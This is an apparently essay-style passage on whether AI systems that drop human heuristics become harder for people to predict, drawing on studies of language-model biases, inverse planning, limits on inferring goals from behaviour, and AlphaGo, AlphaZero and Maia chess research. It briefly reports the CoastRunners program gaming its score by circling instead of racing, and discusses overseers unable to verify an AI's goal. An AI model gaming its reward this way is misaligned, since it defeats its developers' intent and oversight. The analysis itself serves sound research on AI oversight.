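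The Go moves that experts found alien fit the replacement of heuristics better than their shedding. Griffiths cites these moves as evidence that intelligence does not need subgoals. He may well be right that the programs chose them for a small expected advantage many steps later. But no program can search from the opening of a game of Go to every possible end, so the moves do not show how a program would play with unlimited planning. They show at most that a program can shorten its search without using human subgoals.

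### Inheriting shortcuts from people

In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, Mukherjee and Chang call a heuristic mimetic if a language model absorbed it from human writing, and instrumental if the model uses it to save effort. They reason that instrumental heuristics should appear more often when the full calculation is harder, while mimetic ones should appear regardless of difficulty.

Mukherjee and Chang tested this on OpenAI models from 2023. One set of experiments concerned the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the classic version, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and often say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. GPT-4-Turbo never made this mistake in 100 trials, even when the woman had another name. But they also showed it a paragraph about a hobby and asked who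 was more likely to have written it, a woman with a certain job or a woman with that job who also liked the hobby. It chose the woman who liked the hobby in 96% of trials.

Avoiding the mistake takes one simple step of logic, and the model answered correctly when reminded of the rule, so saving effort is a poor explanation. Mukherjee and Chang regard the heuristic as mimetic. The model had probably learned the right answer to the famous puzzle without learning to apply the rule elsewhere.

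The other main experiment used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as 0.9. The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody should pick more than 90. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick more than 81, and so on. Repeated forever, this reasoning leads to zero, the usual answer in explanations of the game. Mukherjee and Chang told the models to stop after a certain number of steps, and said that the other players were copies with the same instructions. After 26 steps, numbers up to about 6.5 are still reasonable. GPT-4 picked 1.0 on average. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.35, but more than 55% of its answers were 0.1 or less.

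Mukherjee and Chang interpret the jump to zero as instrumental. It became more common as the number of steps grew large, and GPT-4, which can handle less text at once, did it more than GPT-4-Turbo. But the two models differ in other ways, and telling them that they had room for a long answer made no consistent difference, which weakens this evidence. The models would also have seen zero given as the answer in human explanations of the game. They may have inherited the shortcut and then used it mainly when the calculation became difficult, which would make it both mimetic and instrumental.

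*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) found clearer signs that models match their methods to the problem. The study used 3,000 puzzles in which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. A solver can test every pair of variables in turn, or go through the observations one by one and cross out the pairs that each rules out. Four language models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables, and tended to switch to crossing out when there were more. They switched less often, and some hardly at all, when the rule linking the variables made crossing out less useful. According to Hu and colleagues, the models adapted in this way without any explicit reward for saving computation.

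But both methods give exact answers, so neither is a heuristic. The models may also have learned from human writing when to use each. The study shows that models can adapt how they reason, but not that they would abandon a human bias once they had enough computation.

### How to tell the four apart

Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. The table gives the prediction for a bias found in people under each possibility. It has separate entries for the two reasons to keep a heuristic.

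| What happens to the heuristic | More computation for each decision | More data about the task | No human examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | The bias shrinks | Little change | The bias still shrinks with computation |
| Kept to save effort | The bias shrinks on small problems but remains on large ones | Little change | Some shortcut remains |
| Kept for accuracy | Little change | The bias shrinks | Some simple rule remains |
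| Replaced | The system makes other systematic errors | Depends on the new shortcut | The other errors remain |
| Inherited | Little change, even on easy problems | Little change, unless the data correct the bias | The bias disappears |

Changing only the amount of computation would not show why a system keeps a heuristic, because one kept for accuracy would look the same as one inherited from humans. Puzzles like the Linda problem help distinguish the two, since they need almost no calculation and no further data. If a system still shows the human bias on them, it more likely inherited the heuristic. Researchers also have to measure how much computation the system used, not just how much they allowed. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this for several language models and found no reliable fall in bias as their reasoning got longer, which is evidence against the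 idea that systems simply drop heuristics when they have more computation.

The two hardest outcomes to tell apart are a system dropping its heuristics and a system replacing them with shortcuts of its own. Either system would get the same good score on a test of known human biases. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to give the system many kinds of problems, repeat each one, and look for recurring mistakes, including ones no person would make.

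## How people predict other minds, and when the method fails

An AI that drops human heuristics will become harder to predict only if people were relying on those heuristics to predict it. So the argument also depends on how people predict what others will do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. An onlooker might think that she has changed her mind about where to go, that she has just posted a letter and is hurrying to her next errand, or that she is erratic. Each explanation fits what the onlooker saw, but each leads to a different prediction of what she will do next.

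### From actions back to goals

Planning starts from a goal and ends in an action. Baker and colleagues propose that people understand others by running this process in reverse, which they call inverse planning. The observer applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer scales the results to add up to one. P(goal) is how likely he thought the goal was beforehand. P(action | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way. He cannot get that number just by watching. He has to supply it from a model of how the agent plans, and Baker and colleagues assume that people use roughly this one:

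P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here exp is the exponential function, and an action's value is how well it serves the goal, minus costs such as distance. β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. An agent with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the best action. To predict the next action, the observer works out how likely each action is under each possible goal, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how probable he thinks the goal is.

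Baker and colleagues tested the theory on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot walked around a wall that had a gap in it, participants thought it was less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached through the gap. The formula gives the same result, because going around is a poor way to reach that goal. The version of the formula that best matched the ratings had a β of 2 and a 25% chance that the dot would change its goal after each move. It did better than a rule based only on the latest move.

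The participants expected the dots to take efficient routes even though they had been told that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. This is mildly encouraging for predicting unfamiliar minds. But the shortest path through these mazes is easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show how well people predict an efficient agent when they can't work out what it would do.

### An agent that sees further than its observer

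Suppose an agent can take a direct route or a detour, and an observer thinks it equally likely to want A or B. The agent's β is 2, and the observer knows this. He is short-sighted, though, and considers only the immediate effects of each route. If the agent wants A, he values the direct route at 1 and the detour at 0. If it wants B, he values them the other way round. His model then gives:

P(detour | A) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) ≈ 0.12

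P(detour | B) = e² / (e⁰ + e²) ≈ 0.88

When the agent takes the detour, he puts 88% on B.

Now suppose the agent looks further ahead and sees that the detour will make A easier to reach later. If it wants A, it values the detour at 1.5 and the direct route at 1, so the chance that it takes the detour is e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 0.73. The probability that it wants B is then 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.73), or about 55%, so the detour is very weak evidence of which goal it has. The observer used the right formula and was right about how reliable the agent is, but he misjudged how much the two routes are worth to an agent that wants A.

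The observer's mistake gets worse when he is confident that the agent is competent. If β is 4 and he knows it, he gives B a probability of 98%, while the correct probability falls to 53%.

Watching for longer may not help the observer either. Suppose the agent wants A all along and takes the detour on seven trips out of ten, about as often as the formula predicts. The table compares this observer with one who knows that the agent looks ahead and one who starts out giving even odds that it does.

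| What the observer assumes | Belief in B after one detour | Belief in B after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is short-sighted | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| The agent may or may not look ahead | 67% | 39% |
| The agent looks ahead | 55% | 24% |

The observer with the wrong model becomes almost certain of the wrong goal, but he may not notice his mistake. After the first detour, he gives a 79% chance that the agent will take the detour again, when the correct probability is 81%. His mistake would become obvious only if the situation changed in a way that mattered to an agent that wants A but not to one that wants B.

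### Learning what kind of mind it is

The open-minded observer in the table does fairly well because he learns how the agent plans as well as what its goal is. People seem able to do something similar. Burger and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental inference*, note that people can represent different types of minds, including those of newborn babies, pets and wild animals they rarely meet, and model this ability as inference about which kind of mind an agent has. Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, propose that people expect others to spend mental effort rationally, and use this expectation to judge, for example, whether someone is distracted. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends the theory to agents whose plans contain mistakes.

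So people don't have to imagine a copy of themselves, which weakens the claim that they predict others by assuming shared ways of thinking. But it may be easier to adjust for a mind that does less than one's own than for one that does more. A parent can predict a toddler by leaving out what the toddler doesn't know. The open-minded observer could not get what he needed by leaving things out, because his model already included the value that a far-sighted agent would see in the detour. If he couldn't work out what he needed, he could only suspect that the agent had some reason he was missing. That suspicion is often sensible, but it fits every possible action equally well, so he would learn little from it about what the agent wants or will do next.

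### Shortcuts in reading minds

Inverse planning also requires effort, and people take shortcuts. *Belief Neglect*, by Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman, reports experiments in which participants ignored another agent's beliefs when they could predict its behaviour without them, and considered them only after training on a task that required it. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) cites earlier work by the psychologist Boaz Keysar, who found that people often project their own point of view onto the person they are talking to.

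Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, explain why such shortcuts could be worthwhile. They start from a classic test for children. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look when she returns? Children under four typically get this wrong. (Researchers now give similar tests to language models.)

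In a simulated version, someone puts an item in one of three boxes. An actor sees this in 20% of rounds. In 5% of rounds, the item then goes to a random box, possibly the same one, without the actor seeing. An observer always knows where the item is and has to predict where the actor will look. The observer can take in only limited information about what the actor saw. Quillien and Taylor-Davies computed the best strategy for observers with different limits.

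The best strategy for an observer with tightly limited capacity was to track only whether the actor knows where the item is. If the actor knows, the observer predicts the box that holds the item; otherwise it treats every box as about equally likely. This takes little effort because the observer already has a picture of the world and only needs to mark which facts the actor also knows. The strategy fails when the actor has a false belief, which happens in fewer than 1% of rounds in this simulation. Observers with more capacity represented false beliefs, but when such beliefs were rare, these observers tended to do so only where tracking knowledge would have led to a wrong prediction.

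The shortcut also fails when the actor is right by luck. If the item leaves its box and returns without the actor seeing, the limited observer stops treating her as knowledgeable and expects her to look anywhere. An observer with no information about the actor would do better by leaning towards the item's real location. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques make the same mistake in experiments. The simulated observer matches young children less well, because they tend to say that Sally will look where the ball really is, while it has almost no preference between boxes.

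In a further simulation, observers could no longer reuse their own picture of the world without extra effort, and they stopped using the shortcut. The shortcut is worth using only when the observer and the other agent see the world in much the same way, so it could be a poor way to predict a very knowledgeable AI. An observer can tag a fact in his own picture as one that the other agent lacks, but he has nothing to tag when the agent knows something he doesn't. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suspect that people use the same shortcut for concepts, for instance by assuming that another person's concept of an apple is the same as their own. They did not test this, and none of these experiments involved predicting a machine. The training result from *Belief Neglect* suggests that people can stop using this kind of shortcut if they find out that it has failed.

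### What behaviour cannot show about goals

Even an observer with unlimited time and attention would have trouble inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the agent wants to take it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's biases and limits. They then assume that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and ask what the observer can conclude about its reward function.

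Without further assumptions, an observer can't infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is easy to prove, because one such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. A more natural example is a chess player who loses every game. She may be trying to win and failing, or trying to lose and succeeding.

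Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can state the explanation. By this measure, three useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
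- The agent always wants to do exactly what it does.
- The agent always wants to avoid what it does, and always picks the action it likes least.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. A person who wants to be healthy and pursues health imperfectly would behave the same if her reward function and her planner were both reversed, so that she wanted to be ill but tended to act against her own wishes. The program that describes her would be hardly any longer.

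These results assume a programming language that can express such reversals briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the useless ones, although they don't prove it. A full account of human planning would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

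People still judge one another's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions, which no one could have learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. Resource-rational analysis might provide such assumptions by indicating which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and point out that it requires human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

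Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that try to learn people's preferences, but their proof applies just as well to people who try to learn a machine's preferences. Assumptions that help people interpret each other's behaviour may not work for a machine. However, an AI's developers also know how they trained it and what they rewarded, so they don't have to rely on its behaviour alone.

### What behaviour cannot show about new situations

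In that proof, the observer could already predict every action. Real observers have seen an agent only in some situations and want to know what it will do in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask when they can be certain that an AI will not make a particular decision in a new environment. Their main results rest on four assumptions, most of them generous to the observers:

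- The AI acts as if it had a model of what causes what in the world, but the observers cannot see this model.
- In the environment where they have watched it, the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision.
- The AI makes whichever decision its model rates best on average.
- The observers know what it is trying to maximise, and can measure it.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, X and Y. In the original environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients do well on X, and half do well on Y. The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which puts their blood pressure at that level. It might seem obvious that the AI will choose X.

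But nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure, and they may differ from the 40% in other ways. If they would all do badly on X, X works for 40% of patients overall, and if they would all do well, it works for everyone. By the same reasoning, Y could work for 20% to 80% of patients. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that fit everything the observers have seen. In one, X works for 80% of patients and Y for 20%. In the other, X works for 40% and Y for 80%, and an AI with this model would choose Y.

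Their theorem generalises this reasoning to any change that fixes certain features of the environment at known values. Observers can rule out a decision only if some alternative's worst possible result is better than that decision's best possible result. This is more likely when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. If 90% of patients had started out at that blood pressure, and responded in the same proportions, X would work for at least 90% of people and Y for at most 55%, so observers could be sure the AI would not choose Y.

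Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the observers and the AI know that part of the environment will work differently but not how, the observers cannot rule out any decision the AI might make, no matter how much of its behaviour they have seen.

The theorems concern certainty, so they don't imply that predictions will usually be wrong. An observer who finds the first causal model more plausible can still predict X and will often be right. Watching the AI in several environments, or knowing something about what causes what, also narrows the possibilities. The same limits apply to predicting a person whose beliefs about cause and effect are unknown, but observers can assume that the person's picture of the world is like their own. That assumption is riskier with an AI.

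### Predicting the result without the moves

People often care less about an agent's goal or its next action than about the result. "Vingean uncertainty" means being unsure what a more intelligent agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a superhuman mind. His editor rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

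The novice who plays Deep Blue is in this state. She can be confident that Deep Blue will win even though she is unsure about each move. Suppose that ten times in a game there are two plausible moves, only one of which keeps Deep Blue ahead. She can't tell which, so she gives each a 50% chance. Deep Blue finds the right move all ten times. RandomBlue, which draws its moves from her forecasts, would do so in only one game out of 1,024 on average. With unlimited computing power, she could work out the right moves herself and would no longer be unsure about them.

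The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. It means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and desires and asking what it ought to do given them. One could instead predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but both methods are far too laborious to use during a game. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes, whether or not bears actually hold that belief.

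Dennett's method requires an agent to be roughly rational, but not to think like a person, so it could predict an AI more accurately if the AI dropped human heuristics. Inverse planning is a mathematical version of the same idea.

### The case that rational agents are easier to predict

Several researchers have made that argument using economics. The economist's ideal agent always chooses what best serves its preferences. This model describes people poorly, partly because they use heuristics. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that it should describe advanced AI better. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could keep paying to swap one for another until it ran out of money. A system that could modify itself would have reason to remove faults like this, since they waste resources it could use for its goals. In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael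 Wellman called this kind of machine *machina economicus*. They suggested that economic theories about how to design rules and markets may suit AI systems better than people, because AI systems may come closer to the rationality those theories assume.

In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. People in laboratory auctions of this kind often bid more. Someone who knew what the item was worth to each bidder could therefore predict a rational program's bid exactly, but not a person's.

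The two formal results also give this argument some support, since in both an agent with fewer quirks is easier to understand. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer who knows that an agent is perfectly rational can learn its reward function by watching it in enough different environments, except for the function's scale, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. If the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, any number of environments may not be enough. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that only approximately maximises its objective and may not detect small differences between options. Observers can rule out fewer of this AI's possible decisions, because they can rule one out only when an alternative is better by a clear margin.

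But rationality alone doesn't make an agent's actions predictable. The short-sighted observer in the earlier example already assumed the agent was a good planner. He went wrong because he couldn't work out how useful the detour was, and making the agent more reliable made his inference worse. In the auction, the observer can easily work out the best bid. Economic theory is most useful for predicting actions when the observer can do the same calculation as the agent, perhaps with a computer's help. The theory also describes an ideal that no real system fully meets, since even powerful machines need shortcuts on hard problems.

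Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an agent efficient if people can never predict a mistake that it will make. An efficient agent can still be wrong, just as a share price can be wrong even though investors can't tell whether it is too high or too low. So as an agent approaches efficiency, observers become more confident that it will do well but less able to predict where it will fail. A reader objects in a comment on the same page that many of the hard safety problems concern systems that are not yet efficient, and are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Such systems do make predictable mistakes, although observers may have to discover them one at a time.

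### When the goal is unknown

Outside games like chess, observers may not know a system's goal, or may know it less exactly than they think. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It was rewarded for its score, and it learned to score highly by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. A spectator who assumed its goal was to win the race would have mispredicted both its moves and the result.

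This is a serious problem for oversight, because overseers often want to find out whether an AI has the goal its developers intended. If they assume that it does in order to predict the outcome, they have assumed the answer. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that pursues its own idea of health, which is correlated with the measure its developers chose but not identical to it. If observers know that the two usually agree, they can still narrow down the AI's preferences in the new environment, but not by as much. If they know nothing about how the two are related, they can learn nothing from the AI's past behaviour about what it will prefer there.

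Some predictions about an agent don't require knowing its goal. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Most large projects need energy, so one might expect a capable agent to acquire it whatever its goal is. But these predictions concern the means an agent will use, and an overseer also needs to know the goal they serve.

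Even an observer who knows the goal exactly may fail to foresee the side effects. An example on Arbital describes someone in the 11th century who sees the blueprint for a modern air conditioner and doesn't recognise it as a way to cool a room. If he knew what the machine was for and trusted its makers, he could still predict that the room would get cooler. He could not have predicted that the refrigerants in many air conditioners would damage the ozone layer, because that would have required knowing how the machine worked, which outcome prediction does not require.

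A good average result can also hide side effects. Suppose a medical AI always gives treatment X, which works for 70% of patients, and treatment Y would also have worked for 70%. These may be the same patients, in which case the choice made no difference to anyone. Or Y might have worked for all of the 30% whom X failed. Bellot and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and show that observers can learn only roughly how much harm an AI believes its decisions cause. Observers cannot tell from its behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well if he had belonged to a different group, because any pattern of behaviour is compatible with either belief.

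## Go and chess programs trained by self-play

Programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves have a known goal and no human examples to copy, so any humanlike habits in their play must come from the game itself or from limits they share with human players.

Google DeepMind built the best-known programs of this kind in stages. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October 2017, skipped the training on human moves and started from completely random play. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess.

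### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop that needs only the rules:

1. A neural network takes in the current position and the seven before it. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
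2. Before every move, a search explores possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates.
3. The program plays a complete game against itself, favouring the moves that the search visited most. The rules settle who has won.
4. A training step adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's visits, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results. The loop then starts again.

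The search decides where to look by giving each move a score:

score = average result so far + *c* × *P* × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

*P* is the network's probability for the move, and *c* sets how readily the search tries moves it has rarely tried. Results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and an untried move counts as 0. Suppose *c* is 1 and there are only two moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 99% and 1%. If the first move keeps averaging 0.1, the search tries only that move for 260 simulations. The second move then has the higher score, so the search tries it. If it works well, the search keeps returning to it, and the next round of training raises its probability.

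After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had started from human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

AlphaGo Zero's network is a heuristic, because it judges a position without working out what follows. Training fits its judgments to the results of a slower method, search, much as experience is supposed to shape people's heuristics in resource-rational analysis. More training computation improved the heuristic, but AlphaGo Zero still needed to spend computation on search to play at its best. After 40 days of training, it had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it immediately played the move its network rated highest, and 5,185 when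 it searched first. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

### Human ideas without human examples

Go players learn standard sequences for fighting over a corner of the board. Silver and colleagues show five that are common in professional play, and AlphaGo Zero found all five during its first three days of training. After 10 hours, it most often played a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played a sequence that professionals also use, and it later came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

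Its games changed in a similar way. At three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. These habits can't have come from imitation, so they probably reflect what works in Go, like the three-move pattern that DeepCube found in the Rubik's cube. The later change of corner sequence is different because the program adopted a human habit and then dropped it. Someone relying on human textbooks would have predicted its corner play better at 47 hours than at the end of training.

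AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in a different order from human players. Ladders are among the first things people learn in Go. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture some stones while the other keeps extending them, sometimes right across the board. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. One possible reason is that a person can see the repeating pattern and follow the diagonal by eye, while the program's search has to play out a long sequence one move at a time.

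The delay makes the half-trained program's errors harder to predict. An observer who saw it handle openings and territory well would assume that it could read a ladder, since any person who played like that could.

### What a 50% agreement rate means

Silver and colleagues also found that the network's top move matched the one a professional had played about half the time. The blogger Leech argues from this figure that even the best people must choose badly at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person and would choose differently on half of all moves. He adds that experts in messier fields should do no better, since Go has simple rules and quick feedback.

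The figure looks less dramatic when compared with that of a network of the same design trained to predict human moves from amateur games. The table gives both networks' results on professional games. The last column is the average squared error in forecasting the winner, where calling every game even would score 0.25.

| Network | Agreement with professionals' moves | Error in forecasting the winner |
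|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 days (larger network) | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A network trained to imitate people still failed to predict 46% of the professionals' moves, and the self-taught one failed to predict 51%. Most of the disagreement can therefore be explained without an alien style of play. Many positions offer several reasonable moves, and two good players will often choose different ones, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the human made a mistake. Leech grants in a comment that his argument wrongly treats the moves in a game as independent. These rates also describe the network's first choice before any search, which is not always the move AlphaGo Zero would play.

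The comparison shows that a program's rate of agreement with professionals' moves is a poor guide to its strength. The self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, although the human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a qualitatively different strategy. They could well be right, since a few different moves can decide a game but would hardly change the agreement rate.

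These figures also show no steady drift away from human play. The 40-day network was stronger than the 3-day one and agreed with professionals slightly more often, but it was also larger, so the cause of the increased agreement is unclear. The self-taught networks were better than the human-trained network at predicting who would win human games, despite being worse at predicting the players' moves. Part of this may be because the human-trained network's makers gave game results very little weight in its training.

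### Move 37

The most famous strange move in Go, the 37th of the second game against Lee, came from the earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from people. Google DeepMind (2026) recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Shortly after the match, the South Korean professional An Young-gil called the move "rare and intriguing", according to Scientific American.

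Accounts of the game, including Google DeepMind's, usually mention a probability of 1 in 10,000. This is an estimate of how likely a human player would be to choose that move. AlphaGo could make such estimates because it had learned to predict experts' moves. A person can also play a move this unlikely. Google DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win.

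AlphaGo need not have planned how the stone would be used a hundred moves later. This version of AlphaGo judged positions partly with a network and partly by playing games out quickly to the end. Both methods can favour a stone that helps in many possible futures, without singling out any one of them. If that is why AlphaGo played the move, the commentators were looking for a purpose that did not exist in the form they expected. Inverse planning has trouble with moves like this because the observer has to think of a goal before checking whether the move serves it.

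Michael Redmond, a professional Go player, described the same problem with AlphaGo's games against itself. He says in Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) that players tended to give up on some openings because it was "so hard to try to attach a story about what AlphaGo is doing". The most baffling moves came early in the games.

Even so, people had reason to trust move 37 without being able to explain it, because AlphaGo had a record of beating professionals. The same was true of a strange move from Deep Blue.

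### How often engines match human moves in chess

Chess allows a finer comparison because people of every skill level play it online. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took Lichess games from nine groups of players, with ratings from 1100 to just under 2000. They left out the first ten moves of each game (five by each side) and any moves made in a hurry, which left about 500,000 positions per group. For each position, they checked whether a program would have picked the move the person played.

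They tested three families of program. At the time, Stockfish combined a fast search with human experts' rules for judging positions. Leela, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, learned through self-play. Maia has a similar network but learned from human games.

Stockfish, which used rules written by people, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The strongest version of Leela, which learned by self-play, matched 46%, and the Maia models peaked between 51% and 53%. These figures support commentators' claims that AlphaZero and Leela played in a more "human" style than traditional engines.

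Surprisingly, limiting how far ahead Stockfish looks, as chess websites do to offer easier opponents, did not make it play more like a person, even though people also have limited time and brainpower. Stockfish matched 39% of moves by players rated around 1900 when it looked one step ahead, 35% at five steps and 41% at fifteen. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version of Stockfish was the best predictor. A tighter limit on computation did not give it human shortcuts, so people and machines must play differently partly because of how they use computation, not only because of how much they use.

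Search can even make a humanlike program play less like a human. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search to Maia, its match rate with human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

They also found that the strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela chose the same move in only 47% of positions, while that version of Leela agreed with the Maia model for 1900-rated players in 63%. All these positions came from games between ordinary players, so the figures may not hold for games between engines. But they count against the idea that programs approach a single machine style as they improve, and they suggest that someone who had learned to predict Leela would have to learn to predict Stockfish separately.

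In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a newer model. Maia-2 is a single model that takes both players' ratings into account, whereas the original Maia needed a separate model for each rating group. The table shows the percentage of human moves that each program matched in games at a moderate pace.

| Program | Skilled | Advanced | Master | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
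| Stockfish, 15 steps ahead | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Leela, strongest version | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 | 44.0 |
| Maia for 1100-rated players | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Maia for 1900-rated players | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

Stockfish and Leela match strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, so a model of good play predicts people better as they improve. Economists make the same argument about rational agents.

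It is less clear whether the engines play more like people as they improve. In the 2020 test, the weakest version of Leela matched at most 26% of human moves and the strongest 46%, partly because a program that plays almost at random matches hardly anyone. In the 2024 test, three versions of Leela with very different ratings all averaged about 44%, and greater strength made no consistent difference. Neither test shows the decline in matching that we would expect if stronger engines dropped humanlike heuristics.

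Human players seem to be predictable partly because they follow textbook rules. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) built a model around advice that most players learn early, such as controlling the centre, castling soon and keeping the queen at home. They report that it predicts the opening moves of intermediate players better than Maia, a network trained on a huge number of games. However, the model covers only the opening, where such advice is most specific, and they chose players likely to follow it.

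### Perfect play that nobody can explain

Chess programs don't need heuristics for positions with few pieces, because they can look up the result of perfect play in a database called an endgame tablebase. Programmers build a tablebase backwards from every possible checkmate. They find all the positions from which a player can force one of these on the next move, then repeat the process until no new positions turn up. Tablebases now cover every position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings.

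Some of the forced wins in chess endgame databases take more than 500 moves. Strong players can follow such a win and check in the database that each move is necessary or at least good enough, but for long stretches they cannot say what the moves are for. The pieces seem to move aimlessly, and a position 300 moves from checkmate may look no more promising than one 400 moves away.

A tablebase's policy is simply to play a move that leads to the quickest forced win. It has no hidden goal, no quirks and no randomness that matters. An observer with a copy of the database can predict the result every time and narrow the next move to those tied for best in the database. Without a copy, the observer can often still predict the result but will have little idea of the next move.

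Tablebases are an extreme case because they store answers without any general ideas that a player could learn. AlphaZero's network is far too small to store an answer for every position, so it has to rely on recurring patterns, which people might be able to learn.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human chess concepts inside the program's neural network. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity on positions from human games, then tested whether a weighted sum of that activity could reproduce a concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They repeated this for more than a hundred concepts, at every layer and at many points in training.

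Many concepts were present in the network, although it had never seen a human game. Most appeared in a fairly short period early in training. AlphaZero's piece values also settled close to those beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Material (the total value of a player's pieces) became important first, and subtler factors such as the king's safety became important later. Kramnik compared versions of the program before he saw the other results, and he described much the same order.

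This is good evidence that a self-taught program can learn concepts that humans use, but the method shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it to choose moves. Some concepts also became harder to detect later in training. For example, the network's activity at first came to match Stockfish's scoring of threats, then matched it less as AlphaZero grew stronger.

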